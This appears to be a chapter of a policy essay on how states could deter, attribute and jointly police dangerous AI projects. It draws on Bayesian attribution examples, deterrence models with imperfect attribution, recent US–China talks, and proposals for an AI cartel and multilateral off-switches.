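If a group is hard to reach, a government can threaten someone the group depends on. Sin calls this indirect deterrence, and gives the example of the United States telling Iran that it will hold Iran responsible for Hezbollah's attacks. The threat works only if the third party has something to lose and can influence the group.

| What a group needs | Who could withhold it | What that would achieve |
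|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Makers and resellers | Slows growth but leaves existing chips working |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies | Stops a run if all of them refuse |
| Money | Investors, donors and payment services | Hurts gangs and paid networks most |
| A model to start from | Developers | Works only before publication |
| A safe place | The host government | Exposes members to arrest |

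A network that trains a model from scratch needs nearly everything in the table. Its contributors use expensive data-centre chips, which many of them probably rent, so it depends on cloud companies as well as Nvidia. A gang or terrorist cell that adapts a published model needs much less, perhaps only a few rented machines.

Suppliers are easy to deter individually because each sale is worth little to them. A cloud company that would earn $10,000 from a suspicious customer has good reason to refuse if it sees a 1% chance of a $2 million fine. Deterring all of them is harder because, as with export controls, one willing seller is enough, and far more companies rent out chips than make chipmaking machines.

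Pressure on chipmakers involves fewer companies, but a chipmaker normally loses its influence once it has sold the chip. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that stop working unless the supplier regularly renews their authorisation, so the supplier could cut off a group years after the sale. They accept that such features would not be perfectly secure, and chips already in use without them would still work.

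Funders are another weak point. Trager and Zagorcheva note that funders are often less committed than fighters, and that investigators can concentrate on tracing the money behind one large attack. Pressure on funders may do more to stop a commercial network, which needs investors or people willing to buy its cryptocurrency, than a cell that needs only a few thousand dollars.

Governments that shelter a group have the most to lose, whatever their legal duties. Davis and Jenkins proposed that the United States threaten any state that even tolerates terrorists' acquisition of weapons of mass destruction, and accept weaker evidence of guilt. That would put more pressure on hosts but also make the United States more likely to attack an innocent one. Trager and Zagorcheva expect powerful states to respond in proportion to an attack, so a sponsor may escape punishment for supporting small attacks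 but not large ones. A government that shelters a ransomware gang might therefore still arrest its members if they began work on a biological weapon.

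## How can anyone tell who is behind a dangerous project or release?

Governments can usually find a large AI data centre and name its owner, but learning who rents it and what the tenant is building is harder. Developers normally put their names on the models they publish, so disputes are mostly about whose work went into them. Saboteurs are the hardest to identify, because they try to make an attack look like an accident or somebody else's work. In each case, identification gets less certain as more countries and companies become plausible suspects.

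### How the number of suspects changes the odds

Suppose an American training run has failed, and investigators are sure that a foreign government sabotaged it. They find code that points to China. Evidence like this turns up 80% of the time if China is guilty and 10% of the time if another country is. With *n* equally likely suspects, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that China did it as

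0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1(*n* − 1))

If all suspects were equally likely beforehand, and the evidence is eight times as likely if China is guilty as if another country is, then with two suspects the probability that China is guilty is 89%. With ten suspects, the same evidence gives 47%, so China is more likely innocent than guilty. A government that requires 75% confidence could act with three suspects (80%) but not with four (73%). To be 89% sure with ten suspects, investigators would need evidence 72 times as likely if China is guilty as if another country is.

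Suspects are seldom equally likely. If China starts with a 50% chance of guilt and nine other countries share the rest, the same code brings the figure back to 89%. Knowing who had a motive can therefore help as much as technical evidence, but suspicion based on motive also makes China easier to frame. If other governments can plant the code, and it appears 40% of the time when one of them is guilty, the chance that China did it falls to 67% with two equally likely suspects and 18% with ten.

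### Hiding behind the usual suspect

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, worked out how potential attackers behave when they know about this uncertainty. Their model has one defender and several possible attackers:

1. Chance gives one attacker an opportunity, or gives nobody one.
2. An attacker with an opportunity attacks or holds back.
3. The defender sees nothing unusual, or sees evidence that points more or less strongly to somebody.
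4. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

An attacker gains *x* by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y* by punishing the guilty party and loses 1 − *y* by punishing an innocent one. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability *b*, its expected gain from retaliating is *by* − (1 − *b*)(1 − *y*), which is positive only when *b* is greater than 1 − *y*. A defender with a *y* of 0.25 therefore gains from retaliating only if it is more than 75% sure the suspect is guilty. An attacker compares *x* with how much attacking raises its chance of being punished, so a country that would be blamed anyway has less reason to hold back.

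The main result is that one country's aggression makes others more aggressive. Suppose three countries attack equally often and the defender can't tell from the evidence which one is responsible, so each is 33% likely to be behind any given attack. If one of them triples its attacks, its likelihood rises to 60% and the other two fall to 20% each. The defender is now less likely to punish those two, and they attack more as well. The escalation stops because suspicion depends on how often each country attacks relative to the others. If all of them doubled their attacks, none would look less guilty.

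A defender therefore can't deter its rivals one at a time. Wolitzky told MIT News that retaliating against Russia and China after every cyberattack would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

The model assumes that attackers gain nothing from each other's attacks, but every country that fears an AI project benefits when someone else disables it. A rival's aggression may then be a reason to hold back, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Attackers should be most inclined to hide behind other suspects when each wants something for itself, such as a stolen AI model or a delay to a competitor.

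### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues distinguish three mistakes: seeing an attack that didn't happen, missing one that did, and blaming the wrong party. Correcting these mistakes doesn't always help deterrence.

| Change | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never weakens it |
| Catching more attacks, with culprits as easy to identify as before | Never weakens it |
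| Missing an attack that would only have cast doubt on who was behind others | Never weakens it |
| Catching more attacks that are especially hard to trace | Can weaken it |
| More certainty about attacks that already bring retaliation | Can weaken it |

In their example of hard-to-trace attacks, Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of the attacks from each country. The Israeli attacks it notices all look Israeli, while half of the Saudi ones it notices look Saudi and half look Israeli. Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50%, so an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time. An attack that looks Saudi is always Saudi. Iran therefore retaliates against whichever country an attack seems to come from.

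Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. Iran is now too unsure who is behind Saudi-looking attacks to punish Saudi Arabia for them, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. The additional Saudi attacks lower the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%, and Iran stops punishing Israel for those too. Both countries end up attacking whenever they can, although Iran misses fewer attacks than before.

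Being able to identify some attacks with certainty can weaken deterrence. In one example, North Korea is the only possible attacker, and the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of its attacks. When the code is missing, an apparent attack now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates less often. As a result, North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

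Sensors that reveal tampering with a cooling system but not who did it may leave an AI company worse off if they lead it to suspect every rival. Logs detailed enough to rule out ordinary equipment faults are a safer investment because they reduce false alarms.

In the model, adding a harsher weapon to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender unsure who attacked will pick the milder one. Sanctions could weaken deterrence of AI sabotage in this way if they replaced a response that saboteurs feared more. The model leaves out the danger of escalation, which is the main reason to prefer sanctions. Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to retaliate more than it would later want to, though for ambiguous evidence it should sometimes commit to retaliate less. The extra threats should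 target the countries that are easiest to identify and most sensitive to punishment, which may not be the most aggressive.

### How often investigators have found the culprit

The most encouraging figures on identifying attackers come from terrorism. Lieber and Press (2013) asked in *The Sham of All Fears* whether a state could give terrorists a nuclear weapon and stay anonymous. They used a database of more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. Researchers had identified the attackers in 40% of cases with up to four deaths and 73% of cases with more than 100, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports. For attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally, the figure was 97% (36 of 37). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

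Lieber and Press argue that finding the sponsor would then be easy, because most groups have only one or two. Their Belfer Center summary, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that Pakistan was the only country that both sponsored terrorism and had enough nuclear material for a bomb. This is the Bayesian example with a very short list of suspects. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, accepts most of the argument but notes that the material might come from an individual, such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, rather than a state.

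Press told a reader that intercepted messages, informers and diplomatic pressure have mattered more for identifying who is responsible than nuclear forensics, the analysis of bomb material to find its origin. Many people expect forensics to be the main method, but he said it needs a good library of other countries' material. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) treats forensics as an important part of deterring an unclaimed nuclear attack. It reports that American capabilities improved until the end of 2016, after which two agencies cut the funding. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) called the prospects for deterring anonymous attacks through forensics uncertain.

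The terrorism figures apply to AI only in part. If terrorists used an AI model to kill hundreds of people, investigators would probably find them, since governments try hardest after the worst attacks. But sabotage of a training run may kill nobody, and saboteurs stay quiet, whereas terrorists often claim their attacks. The 40% figure for small attacks is probably a closer guide for sabotage, though it may be too high.

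Cyberattacks are a better comparison. Baliga and colleagues collect several cases in which the first explanation was wrong:

| Incident | First explanation | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to US military networks, 1998 | Iraq | Three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel |
| Failing centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site | Faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by Iranians | Stuxnet, a computer worm |
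| Hacking of the Democratic National Committee, 2016 | A lone Romanian hacker | Russian security agencies |
| Apparent attack on Democratic voter data, 2018 | Russian hackers | Testers hired by the party in Michigan |

The 1998 mistake could have been serious because the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks seemed to come through Abu Dhabi, and Washington sent a strike team there. Attackers can also forge evidence that points to another country. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to attack the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers prefer to imitate countries that are already aggressive and easy to identify, as North Korea was.

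These cases were all eventually solved, so they can't show how often investigators fail. Governments now accuse foreign hackers in public quite routinely. In August 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and a US military cyber unit warned about QTFY, a group they described as linked to China. Such links can be disputed. After an earlier series of intrusions called Titan Rain, experts suspected the Chinese government, but rogue civilians or another country posing as China could have been responsible, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*.

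### Who runs a project?

A frontier project is easier to find than a hacker, but an intelligence agency must also work out who is using the site and what they are training. If the agency has a 95% chance of finding the site, a 90% chance of then identifying the tenant and a 50% chance of then learning what the tenant is training, its chance of doing all three is about 43%.

The last step is the hardest. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe observe that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure with few other uses, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. A satellite photograph can't distinguish a data centre running a chatbot from one running an intelligence recursion. The American rule of November 2026 that requires some overseas data centres to identify their users should help identify the tenant, but not what the tenant is doing. Identifying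 the company also doesn't settle whether its government is legally responsible.

### Who built a model, and who helped somebody misuse it?

Most publishers want credit, so tracing a model is hard mainly when somebody leaks it or releases it under a false name. If the model is a modified copy of a known one, investigators can compare the two models' weights, because light retraining changes most of them only slightly. Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's outputs, is harder to prove because it doesn't copy the weights.

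American accusations of distillation have grown steadily. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Rowe, *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*, 2026). In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory that SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the government's most detailed public account so far. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling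 models*, 2026).

The evidence for these claims comes mostly from the American companies' own records. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) sets out the figures that Anthropic's September report gave for five companies. The figures cover different periods, so the last column converts them to daily rates.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Per day |
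|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

According to Just Security, OpenAI's case against DeepSeek included claims that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically and had disguised their access by using other companies' routers.

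Records like these can show who asked the questions, but they are much weaker evidence of what the answers contributed to a finished model. When American officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 through distillation, researchers replied that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). A Reuters review in November found that Chinese developers do train smaller systems on American models' output, but how common this is and how much it matters remain uncertain (News Made Clear, *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports*, 2026).

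China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, said that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold China back (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions, but the evidence that Chinese companies collected answers from American models on a large scale looks strong, because more than one American company and three agencies have made the accusations. The advisory is more cautious about Beijing. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), it says the government was "likely" aware, which is well short of saying that the government gave orders.

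Distillation also makes anonymous releases harder to trace. Suppose an unsigned model appears that writes much like Claude, and it is equally likely to have leaked from Anthropic or to have come from any one of the seven Chinese developers Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude. If a leaked Anthropic model would show this resemblance 95% of the time and a model trained on Claude's answers 40% of the time, the chance that it came from Anthropic is about 25%.

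When someone uses a model in an attack, the company that runs it may have a record of the conversation and the account. Anthropic's tracing of thousands of fraudulent accounts suggests that such records can be useful even against people who hide their identity. Developers get no such record when someone runs a downloaded model. Investigators might work out which open model an attacker used, but they would learn little about who helped, because thousands of other people have the same model. Publishing a model's weights therefore removes this evidence as well as the developer's control. Nuclear terrorism is traceable because it has few possible sponsors, but there is no similarly short list of suspects for open weights.

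### Sabotage by an unknown rival

Karl Mueller, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that threats of retaliation are a poor defence against covert attacks on AI projects. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but a government that expects its sabotage to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment. Mueller acknowledges that attacks subtle enough to hide may do less damage. But Stuxnet made centrifuges malfunction for more than a year before anyone found it, and a hidden delay of even a few months could matter a great deal when the leading countries are only months apart.

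The results of Baliga and colleagues suggest that Mueller goes too far in calling better attribution "unequivocally desirable", because some improvements make retaliation less likely. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate, even though it can't be sure who attacked.

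Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works even if nobody knows who the saboteur is. This doesn't contradict Mueller, who is asking how to deter the saboteur. Anonymity makes that harder, but it makes it easier to deter the project, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja are asking about.

The reply is weaker with more than two powers, because the victim may retaliate against the wrong one. In the opening example with ten suspects, if the American government struck back at China, it would hit an innocent country 53% of the time. If it waited until it was 75% sure, it wouldn't strike back at all, and every saboteur would learn that sabotage is safe. Saboteurs who didn't fear retaliation would be a stronger threat to dangerous projects, but they would also have one fewer reason not to sabotage harmless ones.

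A third state could exploit the confusion. In the earlier example, the United States is 12 months from superintelligence, China 18 and a third state 30, and each act of sabotage sets its victim back a year. Suppose the third state secretly sabotages the American project and leaves evidence pointing to China. The United States retaliates against China, which knows it is innocent and strikes back. The United States is now 36 months away and China 30, so the third state has drawn level with China, the new leader, after a single attack. China could deny the first attack, but it would do that even if it were guilty.

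Anonymity keeps a saboteur from building a reputation and also interferes with bargaining. Hendrycks and Khoja write that early acts of sabotage can show a developer that it has crossed a line if other communication fails. But a developer that blames the damage on a faulty pump won't get that message. If it suspects the wrong country, it may make concessions to that country while the real saboteur, still dissatisfied, prepares another attack.

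## Could the two leading powers police everyone else's AI projects?

The United States and China could enforce limits on AI together in a condominium, meaning joint control by two leading powers over what all other states may do. Each would know about the other's operations, so an unexplained attack would probably be somebody else's work. If they agreed to try, the two could probably stop most countries from building a frontier project for some years. In 2026 they agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but nothing they have published covers other countries' projects.

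### The case for joint control

A condominium would leave enforcement to two states instead of ten, which would reduce free-riding. It also needs no friendship between them, since the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons while aiming thousands of their own at each other. But the case for it depends on four claims:

- The two powers control most of what a frontier project needs.
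- Each would lose more from a third country's project than it would gain by sponsoring it.
- They trust each other enough to act jointly.
- Other states would submit.

### What the two powers control

In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips that work together) and China had 15%, according to Segal. Epoch AI's later figures, 72% and 10%, cover all AI compute, so the difference doesn't show that other countries are catching up.

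A joint share of 82% still leaves the rest of the world with the equivalent of about 3 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and at 40% of that speed, about 19,000 of them could train a model on the scale of GPT-5 in 100 days. Other countries have roughly 150 times that many chips. Many of these chips belong to American cloud companies, and reaching the frontier also takes a lot of experimentation. But the two powers can't rely on their large share alone to prevent a dangerous project elsewhere.

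The two powers would have to cut off the supply of new chips, and much of that supply chain lies outside both countries. They would need help from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which would be among the states they were policing.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that two powers would be enough, because the European Union and others already have significant capabilities and private companies may shape how AI is used as much as governments do. But Segal describes the AI world as bipolar, and the count of leading models supports him. Vaynman and Volpe's point about companies is stronger, since two governments that agreed on a limit would still have to impose it on their own laboratories.

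### Stopping third projects or sponsoring them

Let *L* be what each power loses if a third country's project succeeds, and *g* what a sponsor gains in sales and influence. If one sponsor is enough for the project to succeed, and two sponsors split the gain, the payoffs for the United States are:

| | China refuses to sponsor | China sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| United States refuses | 0 | −*L* |
| United States sponsors | *g* − *L* | *g*/2 − *L* |

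If *L* is greater than *g*, the United States does best to refuse as long as China refuses too. But if China sponsors the project, it succeeds anyway, and the United States might as well take half the gain. China faces the same choice. The United States should therefore refuse only if it thinks the chance that China will refuse is greater than

*g*/(2*L* − *g*)

Suppose each power loses *L* if a project goes ahead, and gains *g* by supplying it alone or half of *g* if both supply it. With *L* at 10 and *g* at 4, a 25% chance that the other power will refuse to supply the project is enough to make refusing worthwhile. With *g* at 8, that chance must be above 67%. Two powers that would both prefer to stop a project could therefore end up competing to supply it.

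The two powers are currently competing for AI customers. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI when the two held their first dialogue on the subject in September. Washington has approved large chip sales to the Gulf states. This competition is weaker evidence against joint policing than it looks, because both are mostly selling AI for others to use, and a customer that depends on its supplier is less dangerous than an independent rival. But a customer can use the same chips to train its own models, and a published model gives any newcomer a head start. The Soviet Union made the mistake of helping a customer become independent when it aided China's work on a nuclear bomb in the 1950s. By the time it cut off that help in 1959, Chinese scientists could carry on without it.

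### Washington's approach to Moscow, 1963–64

By 1963 the Soviet Union and China were quarrelling openly, and President Kennedy saw a chance to stop the Chinese bomb with Soviet help. In July he sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a treaty limiting nuclear tests, and told him to find out how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought Chinese nuclear development might be limited or prevented, and whether the Soviets would act or accept American action. Khrushchev played down the danger and showed no interest.

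American officials continued to study air strikes and covert sabotage. A 1964 State Department paper concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify great political damage or military risks. On September 15 of that year, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, but they agreed to ask Moscow about joint measures, from a warning to China to preventive military action. Ten days later the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who treated the Chinese bomb as inevitable and thought it would matter mainly for its psychological effect in Asia. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

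Five years later the roles reversed. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, and in August 1969 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. The Nixon administration discouraged the idea, and soon afterwards it began to seek better relations with China.

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to stop China's nuclear weapons program at some point, but never at the same time. If each had wanted action in three years out of ten, independently of the other, both would have wanted it in only about one year in eleven. A shared fear of a third country isn't enough for joint action, because each power also has to consider what else it wants from that country. Today a joint attack on an Indian AI project would require the United States to attack a partner, and one on a Russian project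 would require China to do the same.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as bargain and collusion

The superpowers had much more success when they sought a general rule instead of an attack on one country. They first had to settle a dispute over West Germany. The United States gave up a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that would have given the West Germans a share in nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union stopped objecting to American weapons in Europe that stayed under American control. In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970.

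The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, because they had exploded one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return they received:

- a right to civilian nuclear technology;
- a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament;
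- a promise by Washington, Moscow and London, in a separate UN resolution, to seek immediate help for any member that faced a nuclear attack.

American allies also had the protection of American nuclear weapons.

Formally, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty is a bargain between countries with the bomb and countries without it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) treats it as collusion between the superpowers, which both gained by keeping the bomb from everyone else. Vaynman and Volpe add that the treaty let the leading powers coordinate efficiently and made things harder for potential spoilers. The two readings are compatible, since the benefits to other countries made it easier for the superpowers to press them to join. West Germany, which depended on American troops, signed in 1969 but didn't ratify until 1975. Japan ratified in 1976.

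Most of the countries that refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were ones neither superpower could or would compel. France and China stayed out until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many governments felt safe under American or Soviet protection and had little desire for their own bomb.

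Other countries would probably resist an AI version more strongly. A state that gave up the bomb could still have nuclear power stations, but one that gave up frontier AI might give up much of its future economic growth. Inspections would also reveal more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about a country's other forces, whereas inspectors checking an AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the country uses it. They call this the "dead zone" for arms control, where nobody can verify an agreement without exposing secrets. But they also note that Iran found it much harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. Even a treaty that some members break can give the others an earlier warning.

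### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argued that the AI safety talks Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to at their Beijing summit in May would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This gives each side a reason to keep talking, but governments that use talks to study each other's weaknesses are still a long way from running joint operations.

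The talks became more concrete in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a system for their countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Washington also wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested asking both countries' laboratories to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

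During Xi's state visit that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House used Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", while Beijing used "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

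The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But China's official account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

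None of the published wording mentions third parties. Bessent described the incident channel as a way for each side to send warnings about its own models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments could still use it to discuss another country's project. Monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks would come closest to joint policing, since the attackers might be anywhere.

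Trust between the two powers is limited. Washington tightened its chip controls again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The two countries' trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Joint enforcement would require them to share intelligence about third countries, which could reveal how each spies. Each would also learn which data centres the other can disable, and how.

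### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" that would include leading companies and more than two states. They doubt that anyone could verify limits on AI itself, so members would only have to make military AI easy to tell from civilian AI. As an example, they note that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, for reasons other than arms control, the superpowers had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and left the space rockets above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

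For AI, members might require:

- a cryptographic mark in every military system;
- special chips or isolated networks for military work;
- decisions that people can trace and check;
- regular audits.

Allies would have to follow the same rules to receive military AI or security guarantees. Members could also impose stricter rules on outsiders. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, treated India this way for decades, as India had never joined the NPT.

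Companies have joined such schemes for commercial reasons. Wood with a Forest Stewardship Council certificate sells for more, and some large retailers refuse to stock anything else. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. The Kimberley Process, which aims to keep conflict diamonds off the market, gives the trade customs checks across 86 countries that companies couldn't organise themselves. These cases are encouraging, but none required companies to give up a technical lead, which may be the most valuable thing an AI company has. Companies would lose much less by marking military systems than by limiting capabilities, so the cartel's actual proposal is easier for them to accept than a condominium's would be.

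Cartels break when cheating pays. In a standard economic model, *n* members share a prize worth 1 in every round. A cheat takes the whole prize once, and the cartel then collapses. If each member values the next round at *d* times the current one, loyalty is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − *d*). That is at least as good as cheating only if

*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

*d* must be at least 0.5 for a cartel of two, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. If the members are patient but think there is a 30% chance in each round that somebody will achieve superintelligence and end the game, *d* is 0.7, which is enough for a cartel of three but not four. A cartel of two is therefore the easiest to sustain, but it leaves the most outsiders.

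Vaynman and Volpe set similar conditions. Any advantage a member gains must be small and impossible to hide for long, and the first state to build AGI must not gain a massive ability to eliminate its adversaries. They expect the leading powers to reach AGI at about the same time and breakthroughs to be fairly visible. But Hendrycks and colleagues based the case for MAIM on the fear that one state could pull far ahead. If that fear is justified, the cartel would probably collapse just when its members needed it most.

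The strongest members may also make exceptions for countries they favor. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its restrictions after the United States, which wanted India as a partner, pressed for the change. Members of an AI cartel would be tempted to do the same whenever they wanted to win over an outsider.

### Would joint control be legitimate?

Supporters of great-power management argue that if a reckless AI project in one country could harm everyone, requiring every state's consent before acting would give the most reckless government a veto. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the international relations theorist Hedley Bull argued that great powers can help keep order by managing their relations with each other and by using their strength over others, and he listed condominium, or joint rule, among the ways they might do so. Small states accepted unequal rules in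 1945, when they joined a United Nations whose five permanent Security Council members can veto the Council's decisions. Many small states could neither detect a dangerous AI project nor stop one, so they might gain the most from having someone else do it.

Opponents object first that other states haven't consented to being policed. Under the law of treaties, an agreement between two states creates no duties for a third without its consent. Washington and Beijing could go through the Security Council, whose binding decisions apply to all UN members. In 2004 the Council ordered every state to help keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. But Russia, France or Britain could veto a resolution that restricted its own AI projects.

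Unequal rules are a more serious problem because the two enforcers also run the most advanced projects. The NPT's nuclear powers at least promised to work towards disarmament, though many members think they broke that promise. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nuclear powers has joined it. An agreement that let the two leading AI powers restrict everyone but themselves would offer other countries even less, and it might be permanent. NPT members could reconsider the treaty after 25 years, but countries that accepted second place in AI might have no bargaining power left by then.

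The argument from common danger therefore best supports narrow rules that also bind the United States and China, such as a ban on systems nobody can control. It gives little support for stopping a French or Indian project merely because it competes with American or Chinese ones.

No government has formally proposed an AI condominium, so the objections on record are to similar arrangements. China denounced the NPT in 1968 as a superpower attempt to keep a nuclear monopoly, and India still calls the treaty discriminatory. In 2009 China's premier, Wen Jiabao, rejected the idea that the United States and China could manage the world's affairs together. Beijing's 2023 initiative on AI governance holds that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or strength. Such statements also help China gain support among smaller countries, but they would make it embarrassing for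 China to join a joint regime. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI. Dutch ministers have objected to Washington's attempt to decide which machines Dutch companies may sell. Segal adds that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea all hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing, which a condominium would prevent.

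### Control by several sovereign states

The alternative is to give many governments the power to stop dangerous projects. In one version, an international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites, and every member state would have its own means of shutting them down. Members would share the benefits, and any government that tried to use the sites to dominate the others would risk a shutdown. The shared management would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put six countries' coal and steel industries under a common authority in the 1950s.

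The rule for using the off-switches matters a great deal. Suppose, as in the earlier example of mistaken strikes, that each government wrongly judges a harmless project dangerous 5% of the time and recognises a real danger 70% of the time, independently of the others.

| Who can stop a project | Chance of stopping a harmless project by mistake | Chance of stopping a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Two powers, only if both agree | 0.3% | 49% |
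| Either of two powers | 10% | 91% |
| Any one of ten states | 40% | Almost 100% |
| Any three of ten states | 1% | 99.8% |

Requiring any three of ten states to agree works better on both counts than letting either of two powers act alone. The advantage would shrink if the ten relied on the same intelligence, or if several of them wanted to slow a competitor and voted together.

Getting the leading powers to join would be much harder. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own and manage dangerous nuclear materials. Moscow refused, partly because Washington would have kept its bombs until the system was working, and partly because no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. An AI authority would face the same argument over who gives up control first. Governments hosting its sites could also seize them, so other members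 would need remote off-switches.

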